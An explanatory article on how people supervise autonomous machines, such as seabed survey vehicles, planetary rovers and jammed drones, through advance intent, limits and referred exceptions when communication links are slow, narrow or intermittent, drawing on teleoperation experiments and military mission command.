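# Supervising the goals and exceptions of autonomous machines when communications are weak or delayed

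## What does it mean to supervise intent and exceptions?

Supervision of intent and exceptions keeps a person in charge of an autonomous machine when the two cannot exchange messages quickly or reliably. Before the machine sets out, the person gives it an *intent*, which consists of a goal, the purpose behind the goal, an order of priorities and a set of limits. The machine then works alone within those limits but must refer certain situations, called *exceptions*, to the person. Mission teams run planetary rovers and some underwater vehicles in roughly this way. Armies have a similar, older practice called commander's intent, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an order so that they can adapt it when they lose contact.

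### One vehicle, four arrangements

Suppose a survey team sends a small uncrewed vehicle to inspect a gas pipeline on the seabed, three kilometres from the team's ship. Radio fades within a short distance in seawater, so the ship and vehicle communicate by sound. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports that acoustic systems reach up to 20 kilometres, but with low bandwidth, high latency and sensitivity to noise. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message and its answer spend about four seconds in transit. This *round-trip delay* excludes any time the person spends deciding. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a group of research vehicles whose acoustic beacons pass only 30 bytes, or about five words of plain text, every four seconds, and not reliably.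 Suppose the pipeline vehicle has a similar link.

Under *direct remote control*, the operator's joystick drives the thrusters, and the vehicle makes no decisions. This barely works over a low-bandwidth acoustic link. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed overlaying the vehicle's predicted motion on slow-scan video or sonar, and reported good control in simulations under conditions that otherwise make control practically impossible. In *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths* (2024), the operator of a swimming robot sends a desired heading and depth in a single byte instead of motor commands, and the robot's controller works out the thrust. This is already a simple case of *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer at the machine runs the fast control loop. The other three arrangements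 are also versions of supervisory control, and they differ in what has to happen before the vehicle acts.

*Per-action approval* means that a person must approve each action before the vehicle takes it. For example, if its sonar picks up an object forty metres off the planned track, the vehicle proposes a detour and circles until a person approves it. Charles Billings, writing about cockpit automation in 1991, called this *management by consent*. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that it requires the pilot to take part, and so to keep some awareness of what is going on.

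In *management by exception* with a veto, the vehicle announces a detour and starts it after, say, thirty seconds unless it receives a veto from its supervisor. The term also covers a looser variant in which the machine refers only unusual cases to the supervisor and handles the rest without announcing them.

Supervision of intent and exceptions takes that looser variant and adds instructions written in advance. The team might tell the pipeline vehicle to map the corridor in order to find places where currents have washed the sediment from under the pipe, and specify that sharp images of these gaps matter more than complete coverage. The vehicle must stay five metres above the bottom and surface with a fifth of its battery left. Within those limits it may inspect whatever it finds, but if an object resembles old munitions, it must keep its distance, send a short report and continue the survey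 elsewhere while it waits for a reply. The software's *permission state* is the set of actions it may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. In this example, it includes inspecting gaps under the pipe from the start, but excludes approaching suspected munitions until the team adds that action.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What the vehicle does if no message gets through | Usual label |
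|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | Every movement | Stops or drifts | In the loop |
| Per-action approval | Each proposed action, before it happens | Waits | In the loop |
| Management by exception with a veto | Whether to stop an announced action | Goes ahead | On the loop |
| Supervision of intent and exceptions | Goal and limits beforehand, exceptions as they arise | Continues within the limits and holds back the excepted actions | No single label fits |

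### Factory managers and Moon machines

The idea of supervising by exception comes from factory management. Early in the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor described managers who were overwhelmed by letters and reports because they felt they had to initial every one. He proposed the *exception principle*, under which a manager would receive only short comparative summaries covering the whole business. An assistant would read the summaries first and mark every departure from past averages or from the standard, whether unusually good or unusually bad. This left the manager free to think about policy and study the people in important posts.

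The principle needs a standard, because an exception is a departure from one. Lewis (1976) complained in *Change Identification* that writers recommended managing by exception but hardly ever defined an exception, which makes the method impossible to apply. Lewis defined one as a significant change with an identifiable cause. Taken literally, the requirement for an identifiable cause would suit the pipeline vehicle badly, because an object that its software cannot explain may be just what the team wants to hear about. The principle also needs a filter that the manager can trust. Taylor's manager still saw a summary of everything and could send for the ledgers. The survey team sees only a few status messages and whatever the software has selected, and cannot check the rest until the vehicle comes back.

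Supervisory control grew out of 1960s research on remote manipulation, after experiments had shown how badly delays disrupt it. In *Supervisory control of manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) set out design concepts for a supervisory control system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan (1967), in a magazine article written with Ferrell, gave space flight as the motive. Manipulators then worked over distances short enough for real-time control, but with a machine on the Moon, commands and feedback would be delayed and the operator could not observe the surroundings directly. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed a remote unit with its own computer, able to make limited decisions but "supervised from home base".

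Their model was a human subordinate who receives high-level directives from a supervisor and sends back summaries, according to *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues. *Telerobotics* also quotes a later description by Sheridan, in which operators program the computer intermittently but receive information from it *continually*. The pipeline team can do the intermittent programming but cannot get continual information, which is the main way its position is harder than the one Sheridan described.

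### What the loop labels leave out

Engineers and regulators usually sort these arrangements by whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives typical definitions. A person in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions throughout its operation. A person on the loop supervises a system that does not normally need intervention to keep working. A person out of the loop rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes while it runs.

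By these definitions, the pipeline operator's role changes several times during one survey. The operator is out of the loop while the vehicle follows the pipe out of contact. When a status message arrives with a chance to abort, the operator is on the loop. When the vehicle reports a possible shell and waits for permission to approach it, the operator is in the loop for that decision. A single label for the whole mission would hide which decisions the operator makes.

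Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, based on causation rather than position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person could step in to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They also show where an older scale of automation levels, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, misses this difference. In the scale's later form, the computer acts at level 5 only if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. These are adjacent levels on a ten-level scale, but if the link fails, a machine at level 5 does not act, while a machine at level 6 goes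 ahead because nobody can veto its decisions.

Baum and Laux call writing limits in advance anticipatory involvement. They class it as a peculiar form of being on the loop because it sets the range of decisions open to the machine but, unlike a gate or a live switch, cannot alter any individual decision once the machine is running. So that the category doesn't cover all of engineering, they add the condition that the person must be able to look at how the system behaves in its actual setting and revise the limits. A limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design rather than supervision. The survey team meets the condition if it reads the logs after each dive and changes the instructions before the next one.

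One person can hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Such a car has to be described one decision at a time, and so does the pipeline vehicle.

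Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor on other grounds. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, without expecting that they will normally do anything, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine and changes what it does. The phrase "human in the loop" makes it easy to confuse the two meanings. They mainly criticize decision software used by public authorities and companies, where they find no real loop, and they accept that a remotely supervised robot has one. Their objection therefore applies only partly to the pipeline vehicle, but the questions they would ask in place of the label suit it well: who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect.

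### Watching is not the same as being able to intervene

The difference between information and action also separates oversight from control. *Oversight* means watching and judging what a machine does, while *control* means being able to change the outcome. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, borrow a definition of control from research on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They place control before or during operation, and say that most oversight detects and corrects failures afterwards or creates incentives to avoid them. Oversight meant to prevent a failure always needs some control, since an alarm is no use to a person who can't act on it. Baum and Laux use the term differently, counting people as overseers only if they are prepared and able to intervene, so their definition of oversight already includes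 some control.

The operator of the research vehicles with the 30-byte link can follow the status of every vehicle on a screen, but at the time of the 2025 description could send only one kind of command, an order to abort the mission. The operator had a fair amount of oversight but very little control. The reverse can happen when an operator sends a new heading to a vehicle without knowing what lies in front of it. Supervision is nominal if the person could not have changed what the machine did, even if they could follow it on a screen.

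Limits written in advance count as control because they constrain what the machine can do. Manheim and Homewood argue that such limits are enough by themselves only where designers can formalise every relevant situation, as they do for a fuel injector that works too fast for human oversight. Where the limits are incomplete, a person has to supply the missing judgement during operation. No survey team can list everything that might lie beside a pipeline. The exceptions cover what the list leaves out, but only if the vehicle recognises them. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one requirement of every form of oversight.

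### Three properties of a link

How much oversight and control a person can have over a machine depends on three properties of the communications link. *Delay* is the round-trip time, *capacity* is the amount of data the link carries per second, and *link availability* is the share of time in which messages can pass at all. "Poor communications" can mean a problem with any of these, and each problem rules out a different way of supervising the machine. The differences are easiest to see when only one property is poor.

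Suppose a link has ample capacity and never drops out, but an answer takes twenty minutes. Direct remote control won't work, because the vehicle has moved on long before a correction reaches it. Per-action approval still works if the vehicle can safely wait and the team can spare the hours, and the approver can look at as much evidence as they want. Baum and Laux count supervision as live if the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A veto must also arrive before then, so the waiting period has to exceed the round-trip delay plus the time the operator needs to think. At three kilometres, where the round trip takes four seconds, an operator who needs twenty seconds to think would use twenty-four seconds of a thirty-second window. If messages are sent every four seconds, losing two would use up the rest.

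When a link is prompt but has low capacity, a yes or no arrives in time because it is a very small message, but the evidence needed to decide does not. An uncompressed black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 307,000 bytes. At 30 bytes every four seconds, it would need more than eleven hours to reach the ship, and even compressed to a twentieth of that size, it would need over half an hour. The operator can still approve the detour at once, but can't make an informed decision, because the only evidence available in time is a few words that the vehicle's software has composed about its own finding.

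It interferes much less with sending intent, because instructions are small. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) encodes a search pattern, such as a spiral or a grid, and bounded values for speed, depth and radius in a 100-bit command that includes error correction. Two such commands would fit into one 30-byte message. Abdullah and colleagues designed the format for a magnetoelectric link, not an acoustic one, and tested the switching between whole missions in simulation, but neither affects the command's size.

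Low availability is most dangerous for the veto, because the vehicle treats silence as permission even when the silence comes from an outage and not from anyone's judgement. A designer could make the vehicle wait for an explicit "no objection". But Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it becomes, so this change would turn the veto back into per-action approval and leave the vehicle idle during every outage. Average availability can also mislead. Ninety per cent availability over an eight-hour survey might mean one lost second in every ten, which hardly matters, or a single gap of forty-eight minutes. During a gap that long, the vehicle has only what the team settled beforehand: the limits, the list of exceptions, and the *lost-link behaviour* (what it is programmed to do when contact fails). If it finds a suspected shell in that time, it can store the report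 and stay away, but it cannot get an answer.

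## Why does approving each action fail when the link is slow or broken?

During an outage, nobody can approve anything. Over a slow link, the machine must wait for each approval, and experiments on remotely operated arms in the 1960s showed how quickly the waits add up.

### Moving and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked operators to grasp a small block with a simple mechanical hand that moved in two directions. The operators could see the hand clearly, but it responded to their controls either at once or after a delay of 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. In Ferrell's later trials, most operators settled, without instruction, on a technique engineers call *move-and-wait*. They made a short movement, stopped, and waited to see where the hand had ended up before making the next one.

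Continuous steering works badly when the link is delayed because the operator reacts to an old picture. If a robot's hand drifts left and the correction takes effect only after it has begun to swing back, the correction pushes it too far the other way. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, explain that a control loop meant to reduce errors starts to amplify them once the delay reaches half the period of the movement. They also cite experiments by Ferrell and colleagues in which a delay of only 0.3 seconds upset people's coordination.

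Operators moved and waited so regularly that a simple formula predicts how long they will take:

*T* = *t*₀ + *N* × (*d* + *r*)

Here *T* is the completion time with the delay, *t*₀ is the completion time without it, *N* is the number of corrective moves, *d* is the round-trip delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. An experimenter can measure *t*₀ and *N* without any delay, then use them to predict *T* for a delay that nobody has tried.

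A grasp that needs ten seconds of movement and eight corrections takes 10 + 8 × 3.2 = 35.6 seconds with a three-second delay, which is tedious but workable. If the formula still held at a delay of twenty minutes, it would take about two hours and forty minutes, and the hand would be moving for only ten seconds of that time.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the rule also held for a conventional arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, all with a delay of 3.5 seconds. Most of the tasks took roughly ten times as long as without the delay. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits, and positioning, the step that needed the most precision, took up a larger share of it. Operators also had difficulty holding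 still during a wait, because their breathing could shift the controls. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (2019) found that movement time also rises linearly with delay.

An operator who moves and waits is in effect approving each step before starting the next. Formal per-action approval works the same way, except that a considered decision replaces the 0.2-second reaction. With a twenty-minute delay and five minutes of thought per request, eight approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes.

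### What the computer improved

Supervisory control was meant to remove these waits by letting a computer at the remote end handle the fine corrections. The early results were mixed. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), people steered a pair of simulated fingers across a screen to pick up a block and lower it into a narrow hole. They could hand the delicate parts to three automatic routines, one to grip and lift the block, one to find the hole, and one to lower the block and let go.

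With a delay of 12.8 seconds, the two people who tried the routines sent about a third fewer commands, and both found the task much easier. But the routines saved them little or no time. One took 207 seconds with all the routines and 210 without them, while the other took 286 seconds with them and had earlier taken 230 by hand. With no delay, the routines made the task take about 50% longer, which irritated both people. McCandlish counted commands to measure how much attention the task required, so the experiment is evidence that supervisory control saves effort, but not that it saves time. There were also signs that people took less care when they could rely on the routines.

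By 1979, the same laboratory had a real arm under computer control. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, tested it on six jobs typical of underwater work: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting samples, turning a valve and digging. They deliberately left out any delay and gave their operators a good view. Supervisory control still improved overall performance for every form of manual control except one, a master arm that the robot arm copied and that let operators feel the forces on the robot arm. Operators using switches or a joystick gained on every job. Those using a master arm without force feedback gained on some jobs, but were faster than the computer at sorting samples and digging.

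The biggest gains came from fetching and returning tools. The computer could replay stored movements because the tool rack never moved, whereas a person had to find the nut before the program could remove it. The evidence is thin in places, since only one to three trained operators did each job, and Brooks and Sheridan calculated the supervisory times for the nut and the valve by adding the program's fixed running time to the time a person took to find the target. Still, the comparison explains part of the disagreement with McCandlish, because whether automation saves time depends on how good the routine is and how clumsy the manual controls are.

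A later NASA test measured how delay and automation affected the same action. In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues had Robonaut, a humanoid robot designed for space, grasp a handrail like those astronauts use.

| How Robonaut grasped the handrail | Completion time | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control, no delay | 25 seconds | 117 newtons |
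| Direct remote control, two-second delay | 48 seconds | 137 newtons |
| Automatic grasp | 35 seconds | 28 newtons |

The 23 seconds that the delay added correspond to ten or eleven waits under the formula. The automatic grasp took longer than a person's grasp over a perfect link but less time than one over a poor link, and it was much gentler than both.

### The deadline condition

In most of these experiments, people could take as long as they liked. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports an experiment that also tested people under time pressure. Subjects guided a robot arm along a path, and at delays beyond 1.5 seconds they began to move and pause, which kept them accurate but made them slow. When the experimenters imposed a pace and a ninety-second limit, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some subjects failed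 to finish. Move-and-wait therefore fails when operators don't have time to pause.

The same is true of approval. A request for approval can succeed only if

round-trip delay + wait for the link + human decision time ≤ time before the action is due.

Timing starts when the machine has a request to send. The wait for the link includes any outage in either direction and the time needed to send the evidence over a low-bandwidth connection. An action's deadline is the last moment when it would still work. For a vehicle heading towards a rock, that is the latest it can start turning and still miss.

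The table applies the condition to four situations. The decision times and deadlines are illustrative.

| Situation | Round-trip delay | Wait for the link | Decision | Action due in | Does approval arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar rover approaching a rock | 3 seconds | None | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | Yes, with 3 seconds to spare |
| Mars rover that could film a passing dust whirl | 20 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
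| Pipeline vehicle approaching an obstacle | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | No, 8 seconds late |
| Jammed drone that must turn back while it has enough battery | Almost nothing | Unknown | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | Nobody can tell beforehand |

On the Moon, whether an approval arrives in time depends on the signal's route. Penin and Matsumoto give a round trip of three seconds. Hambuchen and colleagues give 1.5 seconds, which is closer to light's one-way travel time, but add that routing through satellites could bring the total to about ten seconds. With that delay, the approval would arrive too late on the Moon as well.

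The twenty-minute figure assumes that Mars is about 180 million kilometres away. As the distance changes, the round trip varies between roughly six and forty-five minutes. A faster decision would still come too late to film the dust whirl, because the delay alone is twice as long as the opportunity. But the same rover could wait a day for permission to drill into a rock, because the rock will still be there. The condition therefore applies to each action separately, so the same machine may need approval for some actions and freedom in others.

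Over the pipeline vehicle's acoustic link, a round trip takes four seconds, and the vehicle may have to wait another four for its turn to transmit. Suppose its sonar detects an obstacle forty metres ahead, and it needs the last ten metres to turn. At 1.5 metres per second, it has twenty seconds to get approval, but approval takes twenty-eight. Most of that delay comes from the operator's decision and only a small part from distance, so an operator who could decide in ten seconds would meet the deadline.

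With the drone, deciding faster may not help. A radio signal crosses a few kilometres almost instantly, but a jammer can block it for seconds or for the rest of the flight, so a designer can only work with probabilities. If one outage in ten lasts more than 55 seconds, at least one request in ten made at the start of an outage will go unanswered until it is too late. Turning for home is fairly easy to delegate, but when jamming cuts the link on a battlefield, the decisions that come up during the outage may include whether to attack.

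### Four premises and their alternatives

The case for supervising intent and exceptions rests on four premises: some actions cannot wait for an answer, the link cannot be relied on to deliver one in time, the machine is competent within stated limits, and a person can judge the goals and limits in advance. A short deadline and a bad link are enough to show that approving each action will fail, but they don't show that the machine is competent or that its instructions are sound, both of which delegation requires.

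#### Some actions cannot wait

How long an action can wait is partly a design choice. If the pipeline vehicle slowed to half a metre per second, it would have sixty seconds instead of twenty, and approval would arrive with time to spare. Any speed below about 1.1 metres per second would leave enough time. McCandlish's results suggest that moving slowly can add less time to precise work than one might expect. When one subject's simulated fingers moved at an eighth of their top speed, with no delay, the average run lengthened only from 62 to 101 seconds. Slowing down lengthens a survey more, because a survey is mostly travel, and a vehicle at a third of the speed takes three times as long to cover the same pipe.

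A machine that can stop safely, such as a rover on level ground, can wait for approval as long as its power lasts. An underwater vehicle drifts with the current or uses its battery to hold position, and an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low. A spacecraft in the last minute of a landing cannot safely pause. The premise that a machine cannot wait for approval is strongest for machines like the spacecraft, and weak for a machine whose designers could have given it a lower speed or a safe place to wait.

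#### The link cannot be relied on

Engineers can often improve a link, but improving one property may worsen another. Relay satellites let a ground station reach a spacecraft outside its direct view, but they can also add delay that makes direct control harder. Penin and Matsumoto report that a signal takes only about 0.4 seconds to travel to low Earth orbit and back, but that processing, mainly in relay stations, usually brings the total to between five and seven seconds. Relays also cannot shorten the time light takes to reach Mars.

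Under water, a cable solves almost all of the communication problem. Light in an optical fibre covers three kilometres and back in about thirty millionths of a second, and in 1979 Brooks and Sheridan put the capacity of a fibre at a hundred times that of an acoustic channel. But at great depth, the weight and drag of a tether hamper the vehicle, and a thin fibre carries no power, so the vehicle still needs a thick cable or batteries. They thought the most promising solution was a "garage" lowered on a heavy cable, from which the vehicle would swim out on a light one. A fibre that unspools behind a drone similarly defeats radio jamming, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

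A poor link is sometimes a choice. Brooks and Sheridan thought it was not worth giving up a cable for an acoustic link if a person was going to control the arm directly. But supervisory control needs few messages, so they thought that with it the freedom of movement would make up for the loss. The survey team chose an acoustic link so that its vehicle could roam without a cable, and accepted that trade only because the vehicle can work alone. Anyone who uses the poor link to justify delegation should also be able to explain why the machine does not have a better one.

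#### The machine is competent within limits

Robonaut grasped its handrail well, but the handrail was familiar and rigidly mounted. The programs in the 1979 experiments could unscrew a nut but not find it. McCandlish warned that real objects "are not always rectilinear, nonslippery and almost indestructible", as the simulated ones had been. These tests support delegating only the actions the machines performed, under similar conditions. A machine that can grasp a handrail may not be able to handle a loose cable.

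A *predictive display* lets a skilled operator keep controlling a robot arm despite the delay. The operator steers a simulated arm that responds at once, and the real one follows several seconds later. If the simulation is accurate, the operator can skip most of the waits. Sheridan (1993) reviewed thirty years of such work in *Space teleoperation through time delay* and judged that these displays work well while the arm moves freely. He recommended letting a controller at the remote end take over once the arm touches something.

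Penin and Matsumoto describe a paradox in this approach that they call the Roseborough dilemma. If the model of the robot and its surroundings is poor, the operator's commands may have no effect or make the robot press too hard on something. But if the model is almost perfect, engineers could use it to program the task and would not need the operator. In practice, models fall in between. A display helps the operator work despite a delay of several seconds, while the robot absorbs small errors by yielding when it meets resistance. Direct control can also work with longer delays than the early experiments suggested. Hambuchen and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment on a Japanese satellite in which operators used force feedback to slide parts along a surface and put pegs into holes despite a seven-second delay.

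For delays of a few seconds, a predictive display is a serious alternative to delegation. It becomes less useful as the delay grows, because the model has to stay accurate for longer. During an outage, the simulation keeps running but the real robot receives nothing. Hambuchen and colleagues combined the two approaches. In their system, the operator reaches for a simulated handrail, software guesses which one from the first part of the movement, and the robot is instructed to grasp that handrail by itself. The operator can thus convey intent through a gesture instead of a written order, but somebody still has to be at the controls.

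#### A person can judge in advance

The experiments provide the least support for this premise. In nearly all of them, the experimenter had set the goal beforehand, and everyone knew which block belonged in which hole. The operators had to work out how to get it there. A survey team writing instructions for a seabed it has never seen has a much harder task, and a more flexible machine does not necessarily make it easier. McCandlish quotes the Soviet computer scientist A. P. Yershov's paradox that the richer the language in which people can instruct a machine, the more work they must do to fit their thoughts to it.

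Even short, well-understood tasks produce surprises. Hambuchen and colleagues sorted possible departures from a plan into four kinds: the supervisor changes it on purpose, the supervisor changes it by mistake, a part of the robot fails, or the surroundings differ from what the plan assumed. They expected the last kind to need significant human involvement. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan as saying that people automate what they can predict, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of" the rest. When the link is down, the supervisor can't do that. The premise therefore holds only if the goals and limits leave the machine a safe way to respond to situations nobody foresaw.

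Placing people closer to the machine avoids much of this guesswork. A ship that follows 150 metres above the pipeline vehicle cuts the round-trip delay to a fifth of a second, although sound still carries little data and the ship has to stay with the vehicle throughout the survey. Sending divers down used to be the most productive option. Brooks and Sheridan report that divers worked about four times as fast as remote or crewed machines with mechanical arms. But they also mention high death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea, and estimate that below about forty metres an uncrewed vehicle cost the least per hour on the bottom.

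Sheridan observed in 1993 that space agencies had mostly made a similar choice, dealing with delay by not trying to operate manipulators from the ground. He suggested that the American programme might have got further, at lower cost, if it had been more willing to work with the delay. His criticism implies that placing people closer is not always the cautious option, since it can spend money and risk lives to avoid a delay that operators could have managed.

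Some actions can be neither approved in time nor safely left to the vehicle. For example, the survey team might want the vehicle to move a suspected shell away from the pipe before a current rolled it against a joint. If the link were down, approval would come too late, but losing the link would not make the vehicle any better at recognising and handling old munitions. The team could send a ship with a cable, or divers trained in clearing explosives. If it could do neither, it should leave the shell where it is, even at the risk of damage to the pipe. If the survey would be worthless without moving the shell, the team should not launch the vehicle.

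## How is a person's intent turned into something a machine can follow?

A team that launches an autonomous vehicle must put its wishes into words it may be unable to correct later. Armies have faced this problem for much longer than engineers. Their answer, *mission command*, includes commander's intent and leaves most decisions about how to reach a goal to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics.

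Australian doctrine defines the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The *end state* is the situation that should exist when the operation is over. Suppose a commander orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross at dawn. If the radios fail and the platoon finds the bridge destroyed, it can't carry out the order, but soldiers who know about the column can look for a ford where it can cross.

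### What mission command takes for granted

The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0*, requires competent commanders, staffs and subordinates who work in "mutual trust and shared understanding" (quoted in Matei and Reed, 2025, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*). At the river, the platoon must be able to judge whether a ford is shallow enough and must know roughly how heavy the supply trucks are. The commander must trust the platoon to use its freedom sensibly, and the platoon must trust the commander to stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

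Even armies find it hard to put a person's intent into practice. In *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend, who was in charge of U.S. Army training, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed so much from doctrine.

Hepworth and colleagues adopt Bunker's earlier assessment of how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk apply, while shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some situations. Mutual trust does not apply at all, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine that has performed reliably, but the machine cannot return it. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, nevertheless treats trust as central. Michael cites a survey in which soldiers who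 direct air strikes thought drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, although those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. This trust runs only from soldier to machine, and Hepworth and colleagues would call it confidence, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

A lieutenant who trusts the commander may dare to depart from an order. A machine can depart from one only as far as its software allows, so somebody has to set that limit beforehand.

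Shared understanding is harder to replace. Two sentences of intent are enough for a platoon because the soldiers have trained together and know a great deal that nobody wrote down. Matei and Reed add that mission command depends on detailed reports going up and brief statements of intent coming down. The pipeline vehicle's acoustic link can carry the brief statements but not the detailed reports.

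### Corbett's proposal for jammed drones

Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, applied mission command to small drones in an article for the Modern War Institute. Most drones need a person to fly them and operate the camera, so they become useless when a jammer cuts the link. The few autonomous ones follow a rigid mission plan. Corbett suggests giving drones a version of commander's intent. He considers its most useful component to be the *key tasks*, the significant activities a force must perform to reach the end state. These are discrete and well defined, which makes them the easiest part to translate for a machine.

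In his fictional example, a ground unit has to find certain enemy systems so that artillery can destroy them. Before launch, the unit loads each drone with a list of these systems in order of importance and a set of *target areas of interest*, the places where it expects to find them. Operators fly the drones until jamming cuts the link. Each drone then reverts to its key tasks. It visits the target areas in sequence and uses object-recognition software to compare its camera images with the list. If the enemy is also blocking GPS, the drone works out its position from motion sensors and a map it builds as it flies.

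When the drone recognises something on the list, it calculates the object's coordinates from its own estimated position. It still can't report them, so it flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator if necessary, until the link returns. It then transmits the coordinates, and the operator repeats the intent or gives it a new one.

The return flight is the cleverest part of the design, because it lets the drone regain contact by flying to where it can communicate. But Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone has all the necessary abilities, that researchers have done little work on translating military intent into tasks, and that none have combined navigation without GPS with target recognition. Errors in the drone's estimated position also carry over into the coordinates it reports.

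The instructions also leave gaps, such as whether a drone that finds a minor target in the first area should return at once or search the remaining areas for a more important one. The ranked list does not settle this, because the answer depends on how long the return flight takes and how soon the minor target might move. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that deciding what matters most is inherently subjective and should stay with a person. In Visser's example of a strike with failing communications, that person is a pilot at the scene. Corbett's drones carry no pilot, so the unit has to decide before launch.

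Corbett's drone also receives the tasks without the purpose. If the ground force withdraws while the drone is out of contact, the drone will keep searching on the force's behalf, which is a case of stale intent. Corbett has the drone only report, which avoids the question of whether it may attack, though he accepts that other units will probably fire on the coordinates it reports.

### Goals, limits, plays and tasks

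Engineers can write intent for a machine in several ways, and most systems combine them. The most basic distinction is between a *priority* and a *hard limit*. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which plans how one spacecraft approaches another, keeps them in separate fields of a form. A hard limit rules out any plan that breaks it, and priorities rank the plans that remain. A planner that applies priorities strictly picks the plan that does best on the first priority and uses the second only to break ties.

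An *abort rule* pairs a condition the machine can measure with an action that is safe when the condition arises. Writing one takes care. The survey team wants its vehicle to reach the surface with 20% of its battery charge left. If the ascent uses 3%, the vehicle has to start its ascent at 23%, or earlier if a current makes the ascent harder. The software therefore has to keep updating its estimate of how much charge the ascent will use as the dive goes on.

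A *play* is a named procedure that the person and the machine both know in advance. Miller and Parasuraman took the idea from sports teams, whose coaches can set a group of players in motion by calling out one name. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), they argue that delegation needs a shared task model, arranged in levels so that the supervisor can delegate all or part of a task, and they describe a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft. For the pipeline vehicle, a play called "inspect gap" might consist of approaching against the current, photographing both ends of the gap, measuring its length and returning to the pipe. The team could call the play as it stands or order sonar images instead of photographs.

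A call for a play is short enough to send over a poor link, and using plays has some experimental support. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) describes three experiments in which people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, individual waypoints or both. It reports that the flexible interface improved performance. The opponents also had robots, so the players could not just follow a fixed script. However, the rules and the field were known, and a play covers only the kind of situation its designers had in mind.

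O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, recommended that each task given to a remote robot arm last about as long as the communication delay. People operated his arm over the Internet, with delays more than forty times the arm's own response time. He gave it five basic tasks: read a sensor, move to a point, touch a surface, measure its stiffness and follow it. If a task takes much longer than the delay, the designer should probably split it up. If it takes much less time, the arm will stand idle, so the designer should combine it with another task.

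O'Brien also required each task to reject impossible inputs, to finish even if the network failed, and to leave the arm at rest in a state that it could report. These requirements make a task safe to delegate, because losing contact does not leave the machine partway through it.

The rule, applied literally, would give the pipeline vehicle four-second tasks, which would be far too short if the link then failed for 48 minutes. For an unreliable link, the relevant interval is how long the vehicle may have to work without hearing from anyone. At 1.5 metres per second, "follow the next four kilometres of pipe" takes about 45 minutes, roughly enough to fill such a gap. Longer tasks leave more decisions to the machine, so a worse link requires a more capable vehicle or a more restricted job. Spacecraft with onboard planning software go further and work out their own sequence of tasks from a list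 of goals.

### The survey vehicle's instructions

Written out in full, the intent for the pipeline survey might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The owner will use the survey to decide where to place rock under the pipe before the winter storms. |
| End state | By 18:00 the team has a chart of the gaps found between kilometres 12 and 20, with the length of each and images of both ends. |
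| Tasks | Follow the pipe and run the "inspect gap" play at each gap. |
| Priorities | First sharp images of gaps, then complete coverage, then an early finish. |
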